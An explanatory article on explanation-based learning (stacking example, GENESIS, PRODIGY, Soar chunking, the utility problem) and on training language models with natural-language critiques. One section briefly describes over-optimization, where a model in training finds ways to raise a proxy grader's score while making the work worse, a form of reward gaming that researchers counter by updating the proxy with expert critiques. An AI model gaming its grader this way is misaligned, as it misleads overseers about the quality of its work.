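# Explanation-based learning and the training of models on natural-language critiques

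## What is explanation-based learning?

Explanation-based learning (EBL) is a machine learning method in which a program learns a general rule from one example. The program uses knowledge it already has to explain why the example is what it is, then keeps the parts of the explanation that would hold for other cases. Researchers developed the method mainly in the 1980s and early 1990s, when many artificial intelligence programs reasoned with hand-written facts and rules of the form "if A and B, then C". The method is of new interest because developers now train language models partly on critiques, which are written accounts of what is right or wrong in an output and why. Both methods are meant to turn an account of one success or failure into a lasting, general improvement.

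*Explanation-Based Learning*, Ellman's (1987) survey of the field, illustrates the idea with a student who learns the card game Hearts by watching a teacher play. Each heart a player takes adds a penalty point, players must follow suit if they can, and the highest card of the suit led takes the trick. Someone leads the eight of hearts. The teacher holds the queen, seven, four and two of hearts, and plays the seven. The student can work out why. The trick contains hearts, so it is better to lose it; high cards are a danger later, so it is better to get rid of one now; and the seven is the highest heart that is sure to lose. This reasoning doesn't depend on its being the fourth trick, on the score, or on the teacher's cards in other suits. The student can leave out those details and keep the rule that when a trick contains hearts, a player should play the highest legal card that is certain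 to lose. The rule also works in a later trick that looks quite different, where spades are led and the right card is the eight of spades.

### One example or many

Most learning programs of the period, like most today, instead compared many examples and looked for what they had in common. *Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986), which gave EBL its standard form, calls this similarity-based generalisation. Such a program might find from the voting records of the US Congress that midwestern members vote for farm subsidies. It can find this pattern without any knowledge of farms, so it has no grounds for treating the pattern as more than a coincidence. Mitchell and colleagues consider this inability to justify its own conclusions the basic difficulty with the approach.

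Many different rules will fit any finite set of examples, however large, so a learning program needs another basis for choosing among them, called an inductive bias. A common one is a preference for simpler rules. Ellman describes EBL as using background knowledge as the bias, written as explicit statements about the subject. An expert can read those statements and object to them before the program sees any examples, which is hard to do with a preference for simplicity built into the program's code.

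To learn from a single example, EBL needs somebody to supply the knowledge. Some researchers thought this trade-off natural because people often seem to learn from single examples, though Ellman notes that the EBL literature cited no experiment showing that they do.

### The four inputs

Mitchell and colleagues define the learning task by four things the program must start with. Their main example, adapted from earlier work on databases, is about when it is safe to stack one object on another.

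| Input | What it is | In the stacking example |
|---|---|---|
| Target concept (the paper's "goal concept") | A definition of what the program is to learn to recognise | Pairs of objects x and y such that x can safely go on y, which holds if y is not fragile or if x is lighter than y |
| Training example | One case that falls under the concept, described by plain facts | A particular box on a particular end table |
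| Domain theory | The facts and inference rules from which the system builds its explanations | Weight is volume times density; the object with the smaller weight is the lighter one; an end table weighs 5 by default; 0.1 is less than 5 |
| Operationality criterion | The requirement that the learned rule use only terms the system can test cheaply | Terms that describe examples, such as volume or colour, and easy comparisons such as "less than" |

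The program already has a correct definition of the concept it is supposed to learn, but the operationality criterion requires it to find an equally correct rule that it can apply directly. The definition of SAFE-TO-STACK mentions being lighter, and no object in the example is labeled "lighter than the table". The program can look up a volume or a density, but it has to infer relative weight. Mitchell and colleagues point out that without the operationality criterion, the program could return the original definition and there would be nothing to learn.

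### The stacking example worked through

The example consists of two objects, OBJ1 and OBJ2, and these facts:

- OBJ1 is on OBJ2.
- OBJ1 is a box, and OBJ2 is an end table.
- OBJ1 is red, and OBJ2 is blue.
- OBJ1 has volume 1 and density 0.1.
- Each object has an owner.

The program first explains the example, which here means proving from the domain theory that OBJ1 is safe to stack on OBJ2. The definition of safe to stack has two alternative conditions, and the proof uses the one about weight. OBJ1 has volume 1 and density 0.1, so its weight is 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. The facts include no volume or density for OBJ2, but it is an end table, and the default rule gives end tables a weight of 5. OBJ1 is therefore lighter than OBJ2 and safe to stack on it.

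This proof uses only three of the facts: the volume of OBJ1, the density of OBJ1, and that OBJ2 is an end table. It doesn't use the colours, the owners, the fact that OBJ1 is a box or, perhaps surprisingly, the fact that OBJ1 is sitting on the table.

What remains is still about one box, however. The volume of the upper object matters, but it surely need not be exactly 1. The second step, generalising the explanation, finds out how far each value can vary before the proof breaks. The program starts from the conclusion in its general form and works backwards through the rules that the proof used, collecting at each rule the conditions under which it would apply. The paper's name for this is goal regression (it has nothing to do with regression in statistics). It runs as follows:

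1. SAFE-TO-STACK(x, y) follows if LIGHTER(x, y).
2. LIGHTER(x, y) follows if x has some weight w1, y has some weight w2, and w1 is less than w2.
3. x has weight w1 if it has a volume v and a density d, with w1 = v × d.
4. y has weight w2 = 5 if y is an end table.
5. With these values put in, "w1 is less than w2" becomes "v × d is less than 5".

Every condition left at the end is one that the program can test cheaply, so it can stop and extract the rule:

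VOLUME(x, v) ∧ DENSITY(x, d) ∧ LESS(v × d, 5) ∧ ISA(y, ENDTABLE) → SAFE-TO-STACK(x, y)

In other words, anything whose volume times density is less than 5 can safely go on an end table. Four constants from the example have become variables, with OBJ1 replaced by x, OBJ2 by y, the volume 1 by v and the density 0.1 by d. The constants ENDTABLE and 5 remain because the proof relies on a default rule that holds for end tables and gives the number 5.

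The condition that v × d must be less than 5 does not appear among the facts of the example. EBL takes it directly from the proof. A similarity-based program would have to consider vast numbers of simpler, irrelevant features before it tried multiplying a volume by a density and comparing the product with 5. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of whether the two owners are of different sexes.

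The backward pass is needed because simply replacing every constant with a variable works only in some cases. *A Domain Independent Explanation-Based Generalizer*, by Mooney and Bennett, shows why it fails in others, using examples from STRIPS, a 1972 robot planner that was among the first programs to generalise its own solutions. Suppose a robot goes from Room 1 to Room 2 and then pushes a box back into Room 1. Replacing each constant with its own variable gives a plan that is too narrow, because the box must always end up in the room where the robot began, although nothing about the two actions requires this. Now suppose the robot's pushing action works only from Room 2. Replacing constants then gives a plan that is too broad, because it lets the robot go into any room before it tries to push. The explanation prevents both errors because it records which values have to match and which matched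 by accident.

DeJong and Mooney (1986), in *Explanation-Based Learning*, noticed that the original procedure's backward pass generalises the conditions of a rule but leaves its conclusion unchanged. Their example is a proof that a depressed man who bought a gun killed himself. The backward pass produces the right conditions, which concern one person, but attaches them to a conclusion about one person killing another. A further pass, forwards from the new conditions to the conclusion, restores the requirement that the killer and the victim be the same person. Other EBL researchers had already described this forward pass, and DeJong and Mooney give an algorithm that gets the same result while it builds the explanation.

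### What the method promised

Explanation-based learning was attractive because it could produce a justified generalisation from a single example. The stacking rule is deduced from the domain theory, and the proof also serves as its justification. If the theory is true, the rule is correct for every case it covers. A similarity-based learner cannot get that assurance from any number of examples. However, Mitchell and colleagues conceded that it would be unrealistic to expect a complete and correct theory for most real tasks.

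The learned rule gives a sufficient condition for safe stacking, so it can be right about the cases it covers without covering every safe case. It does not cover shelves, or supports that are safe because they are not fragile. The program explained one example, so it learned only about the cases to which that explanation applies.

### Explanations made of schemas

Mitchell and colleagues define an explanation as a proof. Gerald DeJong had come to the method through his work on programs that read stories. Proving that something belongs to a category is often an unnatural way to explain what happened in a story, so he and Raymond Mooney described an alternative in the journal's next issue.

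Their main example is a short story about a kidnapping. John points a gun at Mary, who is wearing blue jeans, and makes her get into his car. He drives her to his hotel and locks her in his room. Then he telephones her father Fred, a millionaire, and exchanges her for $250,000. GENESIS, the program that reads the story, has not encountered a kidnapping before. It does have schemas such as CAPTURE, THREATEN and BARGAIN, which are general descriptions of how actions fit together to achieve a goal. GENESIS explains the story by fitting its events to these schemas and linking each action to the later ones that it makes possible.

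GENESIS then generalises largely by pruning. It first drops Mary's jeans, which contribute nothing to John's getting the money. The gun, the car and the locked room do contribute, but only as one way of carrying out a capture. GENESIS already has a general schema for capture, so it keeps CAPTURE and discards these details. The telephone call matters only because it lets Fred know that John has Mary, so GENESIS replaces it with the more abstract COMMUNICATE. It also replaces Fred's being Mary's father with his having a close relationship with her. The result is a new schema in which one person captures another, informs a third who has money and cares about the captive, and bargains for the captive's release. DeJong and Mooney argue that the procedure of Mitchell and colleagues, which keeps the terms of the original proof, would have learned a concept of kidnapping that requires a telephone.

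The two views differ partly in wording. Mooney and Bennett say that logical proof suits the learning of definitions, but that for plans it is more appropriate to treat an explanation as a set of causally connected actions that shows how someone reached a goal. DeJong and Mooney still say that a finished explanation of this kind "forms a proof" that the actions achieve the goal. In practice, the important difference is where the explanation comes from. Their program can observe someone else solving a problem and explain the solution, which takes much less searching than finding it unaided. They suggest that a system with extensive knowledge of physics would face an enormous search to invent the light bulb, but a much smaller one if someone gave it the hint to try tungsten.

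They also objected to defining operationality by a fixed list of easily tested terms, because how easy a term is to test depends on what it is applied to. For example, "provable" is easy to check for 2 + 2 = 4, but in 1986 nobody could check it for Fermat's Last Theorem. They proposed counting a goal as operational if the system already has a schema for achieving it, so every schema the system learns makes more goals operational.

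### PRODIGY and Soar

Much of what researchers later learned about EBL in practice came from two systems that used it to get better at solving problems. The hard part of problem solving is usually choosing which step to take. A program that solves integrals may have every legal step available and still waste most of its time on steps that lead nowhere. LEX, an earlier program by Mitchell and others, learned rules about when a step is worth taking, for instance that integration by parts suits a polynomial multiplied by a trigonometric function. These are called search-control rules, and they determine which options a problem solver selects, rejects or prefers. The program must test a rule's conditions repeatedly as it searches, so each test has to be fast. The time spent on this testing later became EBL's best-known problem.

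PRODIGY, which Steven Minton, Jaime Carbonell and colleagues built at Carnegie Mellon University, is a planner that learns search-control rules. It searches for a sequence of actions that will achieve a goal, choosing which part of the goal to work on, which action to try, and which objects to apply the action to. After a search, it explains why some of these choices succeeded or failed, using a domain theory that covers both the task and the workings of the planner. An explanation of a success can become a rule for selecting or preferring an option, and an explanation of a failure can become a rule for rejecting one.

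Soar is a general problem-solving architecture that dates from the early 1980s and is still in use. Its basic unit is the operator, an action that may be internal, such as adding two numbers, or external, such as moving a robot forward (Laird, 2022, *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*). Separate rules propose operators, evaluate them, and carry out the one Soar selects. When the rules do not determine what to do next, Soar reaches an impasse and sets up a subproblem to resolve it. *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) illustrates this with the Eight Puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide within a three-by-three frame. At one point, three tiles could move into the gap and no rule favours any of them. Soar tries a move in a subproblem, finds that sliding tile 8 left brings the gap to the centre, the desired position, and returns a preference for that move.

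After solving the subproblem, Soar builds a chunk, a new rule that summarises how it did so. The chunk's conditions are the facts that existed before the subproblem began and that Soar's rules consulted while solving it. Its actions are the subproblem's results. Soar replaces the names of particular objects with variables and stores the chunk with its other rules, so that in a matching situation the chunk supplies the answer and the impasse does not arise. By default Soar tries to build a chunk every time a subproblem ends, so nobody has to choose a target concept for it. Chunking resembles EBL, although the Soar group arrived at it independently, and Rosenbloom and Laird (1986), in *Mapping Explanation-Based Generalization onto Soar*, call the two "similar to but not the same". Laird and colleagues were also testing a broader hypothesis, that chunking could be the basis of a general learning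 mechanism, able to improve every aspect of a system on every task it can perform. DeJong and Mooney observed that nobody in EBL had claimed that much for explanations, and that most of their colleagues expected to need learning from similarity and from analogy as well.

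## How are models trained on critiques, and does the text help?

Unlike Soar, which learns by adding rules, a language model stores what it learns across its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine how likely it is to produce each next token (a word or part of a word). To give a critique a lasting effect on a model, people can either use it to change the weights or keep it as text and add it to the model's prompt when it might be relevant.

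Developers usually update a model's weights using much less information than a critique contains. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a test or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A score of 0 on a page of algebra doesn't show which line was wrong, while a critique can identify the line and suggest a correction. It is hard to show that this extra detail helps, however obvious that seems, because most methods that add critiques also add something else, such as correct solutions or the judgement of a stronger model.

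### Imitating a corrected answer

One early method uses the critique to get a better answer, and then trains the model on the answer. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, call it imitation learning from language feedback. For programming tasks it works like this:

1. The model writes programs for a task, and the researchers pick out one that fails the task's tests.
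2. A person writes a critique of the program, covering what is wrong and how to fix it.
3. A second model receives the task, the program and the critique, and writes refinements.
4. The researchers keep a refinement that passes the tests and fine-tune the original model on it. That is, they adjust the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce this program when it sees the task alone.

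In their example, the task is to add up every other element of a list, but the model's program adds up all of them. The annotator points this out and recommends slicing the list in steps of two, and the refinement replaces `sum(lst)` with `sum(lst[::2])`. Summaries can't be checked with tests, so for those the researchers used a language model to choose the refinement that best incorporated the critique.

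By step 4 the critique is no longer used. The model trains on tasks paired with correct programs, and the critique served only to find those programs, which makes the results hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned CodeGen-Mono, a programming model with 6 billion parameters, on just 78 refinements. Its first attempt at beginner-level Python tasks was then right 36% of the time, up from 26% before training. Fine-tuning on the benchmark's own correct solutions to the same tasks gave only 22%, so correct programs are evidently not all equally good to learn from. Chen and colleagues suspect that the refinements worked better because they resemble what the model already tends to write. If so, some of the benefit comes from the style of the corrected programs and has little to do with what the critiques contained.

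The critiques did matter for the repairs. Before any fine-tuning, the model's success rate within ten tries was 13.8% with the right critique and 4.0% when the researchers shuffled the critiques so that each program came with an unrelated one. Nobody trained a model on the refinements from shuffled critiques. That experiment would reveal less than it seems to, because the tests would still remove every wrong refinement and leave a smaller set of correct programs.

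### Learning to write the critique

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, train the model to produce critiques. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the weights θ to maximise log P(y | x; θ), the log-probability of a good answer y given a question x. Critique fine-tuning instead maximises log P(c | x, y; θ), the log-probability of a critique c given the question and an answer y that may be flawed. After training, the model answers questions directly, without writing critiques.

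Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, criticise 50,000 answers in a dataset drawn from educational and quiz websites. It judged a little under half of them wrong. The team trained three models of about 7 billion parameters on the critiques and, for comparison, trained the same models to imitate answers instead. Averaged over six maths benchmarks, training on critiques beat the best version of imitation by 3.5, 6.7 and 10.4 points on the three models.

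Access to a stronger model's knowledge doesn't explain the gain. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B to imitate GPT-4o's own answers gave an average of 50.4%, against 57.1% for GPT-4o's critiques, and even critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini gave 52.0%. Nor is the gain explained by critiques being longer than answers and so containing more to learn from, since a set of short critiques still gave 55.2%.

However, the advantage only partly held when *Critique-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the method with 4,000 training problems and a different mix of benchmarks. The method scored higher than imitation of expert solutions on one model (34.8% to 33.0%) but lower on another (54.2% to 56.3%). It is also unclear why learning to criticise answers should make a model better at producing them. A critique of a maths solution often contains correct maths, so the model may just be imitating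 good reasoning in another format. Pairing critiques with answers they weren't written about would help to settle this, but changing the critiques' length or author doesn't.

### Retrying with a critique

Much reinforcement learning on language models uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model makes several attempts at the same problem. An attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's average score. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt fails and scores 0, every advantage is also 0, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

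Zhang and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, after reinforcement learning of this kind, still failed 29% of its training problems on all four tries. They then let it retry these problems with different kinds of help. When told only that its solution was wrong, it corrected 7.1% of them. Adding the right final answer made no difference (6.9%). With a step-by-step critique written by a model, it corrected 55.4%. So the critique provided useful information beyond the final answer, though a critic that can find the faulty step may well write out the correct one too.

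They argue from the size of the search that critiques should have a large effect. Suppose a solution has L steps and there are S options for each. A model that finds out only whether the finished solution is right may have to try on the order of S^L solutions. If a critique identifies the first wrong step, the model can fix one step at a time, in about S × L tries. If the critique also supplies the right step, about L tries are enough. With ten steps and five options, these numbers are 9,765,625, 50 and 10. The argument assumes that the critiques are correct.

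Their training method, Critique-GRPO, applies this to problems on which the whole group of attempts has failed. The model writes refinements with the help of critiques, a few of these join the group (correct ones first), and training treats them as if they were attempts at the original problem. On the Qwen2.5 model this raised the average over eight benchmarks from 41.2% to 47.1%, but the method changes several things at once. Zhang and colleagues added the changes one at a time:

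| Version of the training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 41.2% |
| Remove a penalty for moving far from the starting model | 42.7% |
| Add one refinement, picked at random | 43.3% |
| Prefer correct refinements | 44.0% |
| Give more weight to unlikely tokens in the refinements | 47.1% |

Adding refinements contributed only 0.6 points, and reweighting contributed 3.1. But the reweighting acts on refinements that came from critiques, so these figures don't show how much of the gain is due to the critiques. A more informative test runs the complete method with just the verdict "incorrect" in place of the step-by-step critique. The average is then 44.6%, about 2.5 points lower than with the full critique. In the same comparison on Qwen3-8B, a newer model, the difference is 2.2 points.

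A model can also get better at using critiques without getting much better at the task. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning on conversations of attempt, critique and retry improved the second attempts but barely improved the first. Users mostly want the first attempt to be right, and often have no critique to offer. So Song and colleagues train the model to produce the second attempt from the original problem alone. They call this self-distillation, since distillation means training one model to reproduce another's outputs, and here both are the same model with different prompts.

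The choice of average matters here. Suppose two of eight first attempts succeed, and all eight second attempts succeed with critiques. If the baseline is the average of the second attempts, each second attempt has an advantage of 1 − 1 = 0, so the model learns less as the critiques get better. Song and colleagues use the average of the first attempts instead, which gives an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. In a separate method, they train the model to predict the critiques, much as Wang and colleagues do. Each method beat ordinary GRPO on reasoning puzzles, competition maths and creative writing. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) combines the two ideas for models that act in an environment, using the environment's responses both as prediction targets and as the feedback to distil.

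### Scoring the same attempt twice

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, do without the second attempt. They compute how likely the model was to write each token of its first attempt, and then compute it again with the feedback in the prompt. The advantage of the token y_t is

A_t = log [ P(y_t | x, f, y_<t) / P(y_t | x, y_<t) ],

where x is the question, f is the feedback and y_<t is the attempt up to that point. If a token had a probability of 0.8 without the feedback and 0.1 with it, its advantage is log(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1, and training makes it less likely. A token that the feedback doesn't affect has an advantage of 0. In one of their examples, the model writes a function that returns the numbers up to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n". The probabilities fall at the few tokens that contain the mistake and hardly change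 elsewhere. GRPO would have given the same advantage to every token in the function.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, this method reached 48.8% against 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. Not all of this gain can be credited to the written feedback. The prompt includes the error message only when no attempt in the group has solved the problem, and otherwise contains a successful program instead. Hübotter and colleagues also tested the method on science questions and tool use with only successful attempts and no written feedback, and it still beat GRPO, by 70.2% to 66.6%.

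The evidence that the text helps is better in tasks that take many steps. Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, train a model both to act and to predict in words where an action will lead. The model writes critiques from these predictions, uses them to refine its actions, and then learns to imitate the refined actions. In simulated customer service for a shop, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way handled 42% of cases correctly, against 32% with GRPO. With a 32-billion-parameter model the gap was smaller, 56% to 51%. When Hong and colleagues used critiques only to choose the best of several sampled actions, the smaller model handled 29% of cases correctly, so much of the benefit seems to have come from using the text to work out a better action. The method had no clear advantage on maths problems, where the model takes a single action. The critiques were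 also worse than a purely numerical critic at predicting how a case would turn out, explaining 33% of the variation in results compared with 41%.

### Training the grader

Many of these methods rely on a test that can tell whether an answer is right. There is no such test for a short story, and no expert has time to read the hundred thousand stories that reinforcement learning might take. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, therefore use critiques to improve the grader. Their grader is a proxy reward model, a language model that scores outputs during training in place of the expert. The danger with any such proxy is over-optimization, in which the model in training finds ways to raise the proxy's score that make the work worse. To correct for this they repeat three steps:

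1. Train the model against the proxy's scores for a while.
2. Collect the expert's critiques and scores of the model's latest outputs.
3. Use these to update the proxy, then resume training.

They tried this in two settings. In one, the small open model Qwen3-8B wrote stories of about 1,000 words, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 received proposals for AI alignment research and wrote a plan for the best first experiment, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. Each proxy was based on the model in training, so it was much weaker than the expert. The expert wrote a long critique of each output before scoring it out of 100.

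To find out how much improvement was possible, Ye and Benton first trained each model directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 of them. This raised the expert's score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They then report each cheaper method by the share of this gap that it recovers:

share recovered = (score reached − starting score) / (best score − starting score)

Recovering 35% of the gap therefore means a gain of about 14 points for stories, or 6 for plans.

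| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy with the expert's grading instructions, never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Prompt optimization: rewriting the writer's instructions in the light of critiques | 0% | 25% |
| Rubrics in the proxy's prompt | Up to 35% | About 35% |
| Few-shot prompt: the same graded examples for every task | Largely ineffective | Largely ineffective |
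| Few-shot prompt: separate graded examples for each task | About 35% | No improvement |
| Fine-tuning the proxy on critiques and scores | 80% to 100% | 100% |

The prompt-based methods in this table store the content of the critiques as text. To make a rubric, for instance, the expert model compares ten of its own gradings with the proxy's and writes a detailed marking guide, which is added to the proxy's prompt. Rubrics recovered four times as much as the unmodified proxy for stories but slightly less than it for plans, so the expert's advice seems not to have helped a grader that was already fairly good. In both settings, rewriting the rubric after the first round added little.

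Changing the proxy's weights worked much better. Fine-tuning on the expert's full gradings recovered the whole gap with a tenth as many expert samples as direct training for plans, and a third as many for stories. With up to a twentieth as many, it recovered about 80% of the gap for stories. The story version that used the fewest expert samples still began with 3,000 graded stories and added 1,500 in each round. Fine-tuning on only a few graded stories made the proxy agree with the expert less than before. The critiques also had to be recent. When Ye and Benton restarted the writer from scratch, a proxy trained only on critiques of the original model's stories could not recover the full gap, while proxies from later rounds could.

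They also trained a proxy on the scores alone, with the same amount of data as the version that recovered the whole gap. Over-optimization set in within 200 training steps in every round, whereas the proxy trained on the full gradings held up through rounds of 800 steps. Each update brought the scores-only proxy back into agreement with the expert, but the agreement collapsed again as the writer changed. Another proxy, trained only on the critiques, did as well as one trained on both critiques and scores.

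This is weaker evidence for the text than it looks, because the scores-only proxy lacked more than the critiques. It used a scalar head, an added output that produces a number directly, so it also didn't reason in writing before giving a score. That reasoning may explain why the other proxies were hard to exploit. A cleaner comparison would keep the written reasoning and train the proxy only to arrive at the expert's score. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice, and they report that runs with identical data can differ a good deal. Their expert is a language model, which writes faster and perhaps more consistently than a person would.

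Recognising a good proxy in advance would save a lot of training. Ye and Benton show that, to a first approximation, a small training step on the proxy changes the expert's score in proportion to the average product of the proxy's advantages and the expert's scores. So training on the proxy should raise the expert's score as long as the two graders tend to prefer the same outputs. This average product was useful for choosing between similar proxies, but it overestimated the gains from training and often predicted a rise while the expert's score was falling.

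### True critiques and shuffled ones

A direct way to test whether a critique's content matters is to train on mismatched critiques. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* with controllers for simulated robots and vehicles. Their controllers learn from a small set of expert demonstrations and a larger set of mixed quality. A hand-built program labels every action in these demonstrations with a few phrases about how far the task has progressed, whether the action is good, and how to move instead. A small language model learns to predict the label from the situation and the action. The controller then learns to copy the expert, with an extra penalty whenever the language model assigns the expert's label a lower probability for the controller's action than for the expert's action.

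Yang and colleagues also reduced the labels to simpler signals. Over their eight tasks, a simple controller that only copied the expert succeeded 71.8% of the time on average. The average was 73.3% with the labels reduced to a single reward, 74.2% with a set of categories, and 79.2% with the full text. The text did at least as well as the reward on every task. Its lead over the categories is harder to interpret, since they say the categories carry the same information. More than half of that lead comes from one task, hammering a nail, and the categories did better than the text on two others.

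They ran the shuffled control on the task of putting a lid on a box. The simple controller succeeded 80.4% of the time with the true labels, 55.6% with shuffled labels, and 54.8% with no labels, so labels in the right format but attached to the wrong actions gave almost no benefit. Labels from o4-mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model, did no better than shuffled ones (55.2%), and its advice on movement agreed with the hand-built program's only 18.8% of the time. Accurate labels in longer and more varied language gave 68.0%, so wording mattered too. The differences were smaller for a more elaborate type of controller, which succeeded 69.2% of the time with true labels, 62.4% with shuffled labels, and 64.8% with none.

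This evidence comes from one task, with labels assembled from stock phrases, and the learner is not a language model. The comparisons for language models are less direct. Chen and colleagues shuffled critiques when the model was making repairs, and Zhang and colleagues replaced explanations with verdicts alone, but neither experiment trained a model on critiques of other answers. Together they suggest that the explanation helps, by a couple of points in maths and perhaps by much more where no test exists.

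### How the two methods correspond

Training on critiques has counterparts for the main parts of EBL:

| Explanation-based learning | Training on critiques |
|---|---|
| Domain theory | The critic's knowledge |
| Explanation of the example | Critique of the output |
| Learned rule, such as a search-control rule or a chunk | Change in the weights, or a stored lesson |

The training that Song and colleagues describe lets a model succeed on the first attempt at tasks that used to require a critique and a retry. Similarly, a chunk in Soar lets the system avoid an impasse it has reached before.

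Critiques differ in important ways from the explanations in EBL, which are proofs from a domain theory that researchers wrote out. Nobody can write out everything a critic knows, and nothing guarantees that a critique follows from that knowledge. Wang and colleagues found mistakes in about 20% of the 50 GPT-4o critiques they inspected.

Training on critiques also has no counterpart to EBL's backward pass, which works out how far the lesson should apply. The method of Hübotter and colleagues does something a little like this when it picks out the tokens that the feedback bears on, but it doesn't identify the other cases in which the same correction would be right. How far the correction carries over depends on how the change in the weights happens to affect the model's other outputs. This may be part of why EBL could learn from one example while the proxies of Ye and Benton needed thousands,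 although researchers have also trained models on many critiques of a single problem.

Finally, changing a model's weights doesn't increase the computation it does for each token, whereas a new rule in PRODIGY or Soar adds conditions to test. A stored lesson is much more like a rule. People can read and delete it, but the model has to process it every time it appears in the prompt, even when it is irrelevant.

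## Why did learning slow the early systems down?

A program must test a rule's conditions to determine whether the rule applies. PRODIGY tests its search-control rules at every decision, and Soar compares its chunks with the current situation on every cycle. Every test takes time, but a rule saves time only when it applies. If the tests take more time in total than the rules save, learning makes the program slower, even though every rule it has learned is true.

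In *Acquiring effective search control rules*, Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987) wrote that for PRODIGY, the benefits of applying learned knowledge must, over time, outweigh the effort of checking whether it applies. When they don't, learning slows the system down, which is known as the utility problem. In *A Reply to Zito-Wolf's Book Review of Learning Search Control Knowledge*, Minton (1991) considered the main contribution of his 1988 book about PRODIGY to be its account of this problem and of ways to deal with it.

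### When a correct rule isn't worth keeping

Minton measured the value of a rule with a simple formula:

utility = (average savings × application frequency) − average match cost

The average savings are the time the rule saves when it applies. The application frequency is the share of tests in which it applies, and the average match cost is the time one test takes.

Suppose a planner for a warehouse robot learns never to try lifting a box that is too heavy for the robot if there is a trolley in the same room. The rule is correct, and it saves 200 milliseconds of pointless search each time it applies. But it applies in only 1 test out of 100, and each test takes 5 milliseconds because the planner has to look through all the trolleys. The utility is 200 × 0.01 − 5 = −3 milliseconds per test. Over 10,000 tests, the planner spends 50 seconds checking the rule to save 20 seconds of search.

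This calculation depends on the problems the robot meets, but not on whether the rule is true. In a warehouse with more heavy boxes, where the rule applied in 1 test out of 20, its utility would be 200 × 0.05 − 5 = +5 milliseconds, and the planner should keep it.

The operationality criterion was supposed to make learned rules efficient to use, but it only requires that a rule's terms be easy to test. A rule can meet that requirement and still have too many conditions, or apply too rarely, to be worth testing. Zito-Wolf (1991) explains in *Book Review* that Minton proposed equating operationality with measured utility instead.

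### What PRODIGY gained

PRODIGY addressed the utility problem in two ways. It first compressed each new rule, simplifying the conditions so that they took less time to test. Then it monitored the rule in use. It used the example that had produced the rule to estimate how much time each application saved, and it directly measured the time spent testing the rule's conditions. When the total testing time exceeded the total estimated time saved, PRODIGY deleted the rule.

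Minton tested PRODIGY on several hundred problems in three domains: stacking blocks, moving a robot and boxes between rooms, and scheduling jobs in a workshop. The learned rules consistently made it 2 to 3 times faster, close to the speedup from handwritten rules. It typically kept only about 20% of the rules it generated. According to Zito-Wolf, Minton's experiments showed that compression and utility filtering were both critical to the speedup.

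A speedup by a factor of 2 or 3 looks small for a method meant to shorten searches that can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Zito-Wolf wondered why the exponential growth didn't appear in the results. Minton replied that he had set a time limit on every run, and that the planner without learned rules often reached it on the larger problems. Those searches would have taken longer if allowed to continue, so the reported speedup probably understates the benefit on hard problems.

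The tests were favourable to learning in other ways. Minton gave PRODIGY training problems in order of increasing difficulty, because simple problems tended to produce more useful rules. Complicated problems led to overly specific rules, a weakness that Etzioni and Minton later analysed in *Why EBL Produces Overly-Specific Knowledge*. Compression also relied partly on facts about each domain that people supplied. Without these facts, performance after learning in the block-stacking domain was about 30% worse, though still much better than with no learning.

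Most of the useful rules, such as the one against trying to stack a block on itself, came from explanations of failures or of cases where achieving one goal undid another. Few came from successes. Minton warned against concluding that failures are always better to learn from, since a plan that worked can be just as valuable if the program can reuse it often.

### Five chunks that quadrupled the match time

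PRODIGY could delete a rule that took more time to use than it saved, but Soar kept every chunk, and in some tasks a few chunks were enough to slow it down. In *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990) ran Soar on eight tasks before and after chunking. They measured how many actions its rules carried out and the match time per action.

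| Task | Chunks learned | Actions fell by a factor of | Time per action rose by a factor of about | Overall speedup in matching (below 1 is a slowdown) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Puzzle | 11 | 6.53 | 7 | 0.99 |
| 2-Queens | 3 | 5.21 | 17 | 0.32 |
| Grid | 14 | 13.54 | 17 | 0.85 |
| Magic-square | 5 | 6.59 | 25 | 0.25 |
| Syllogisms | 10 | 11.59 | 1.1 | 10.27 |
| Monkey and Bananas | 4 | 6.20 | 1.2 | 5.16 |
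| Water jug | 11 | 9.13 | 1.8 | 5.22 |
| Farmer | 14 | 11.09 | 2.2 | 5.04 |

Chunking greatly reduced the number of actions in every task. In Magic-square, it cut the number by a factor of 6.59, but matching took 25 times as long per action, so total match time rose fourfold. Total run time, which includes Soar's other work, rose less, from 13.9 to 18.7 seconds. In the Grid task, total run time fell from 23.4 to 12.7 seconds.

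Such cases were also rare. Soar's users had tried several dozen tasks by then, and Tambe and colleagues found expensive chunks only in the four at the top of the table. They still considered the problem serious because they wanted Soar to learn continually with nobody supervising it, and they could not guarantee that the next chunk would be harmless.

### Why one rule can take so long to test

The computation needed to match a chunk depends more on the number of different ways its conditions can match than on the number of conditions. Chunks that needed a lot of computation had only slightly more conditions on average (23.2) than those that needed little (18.2).

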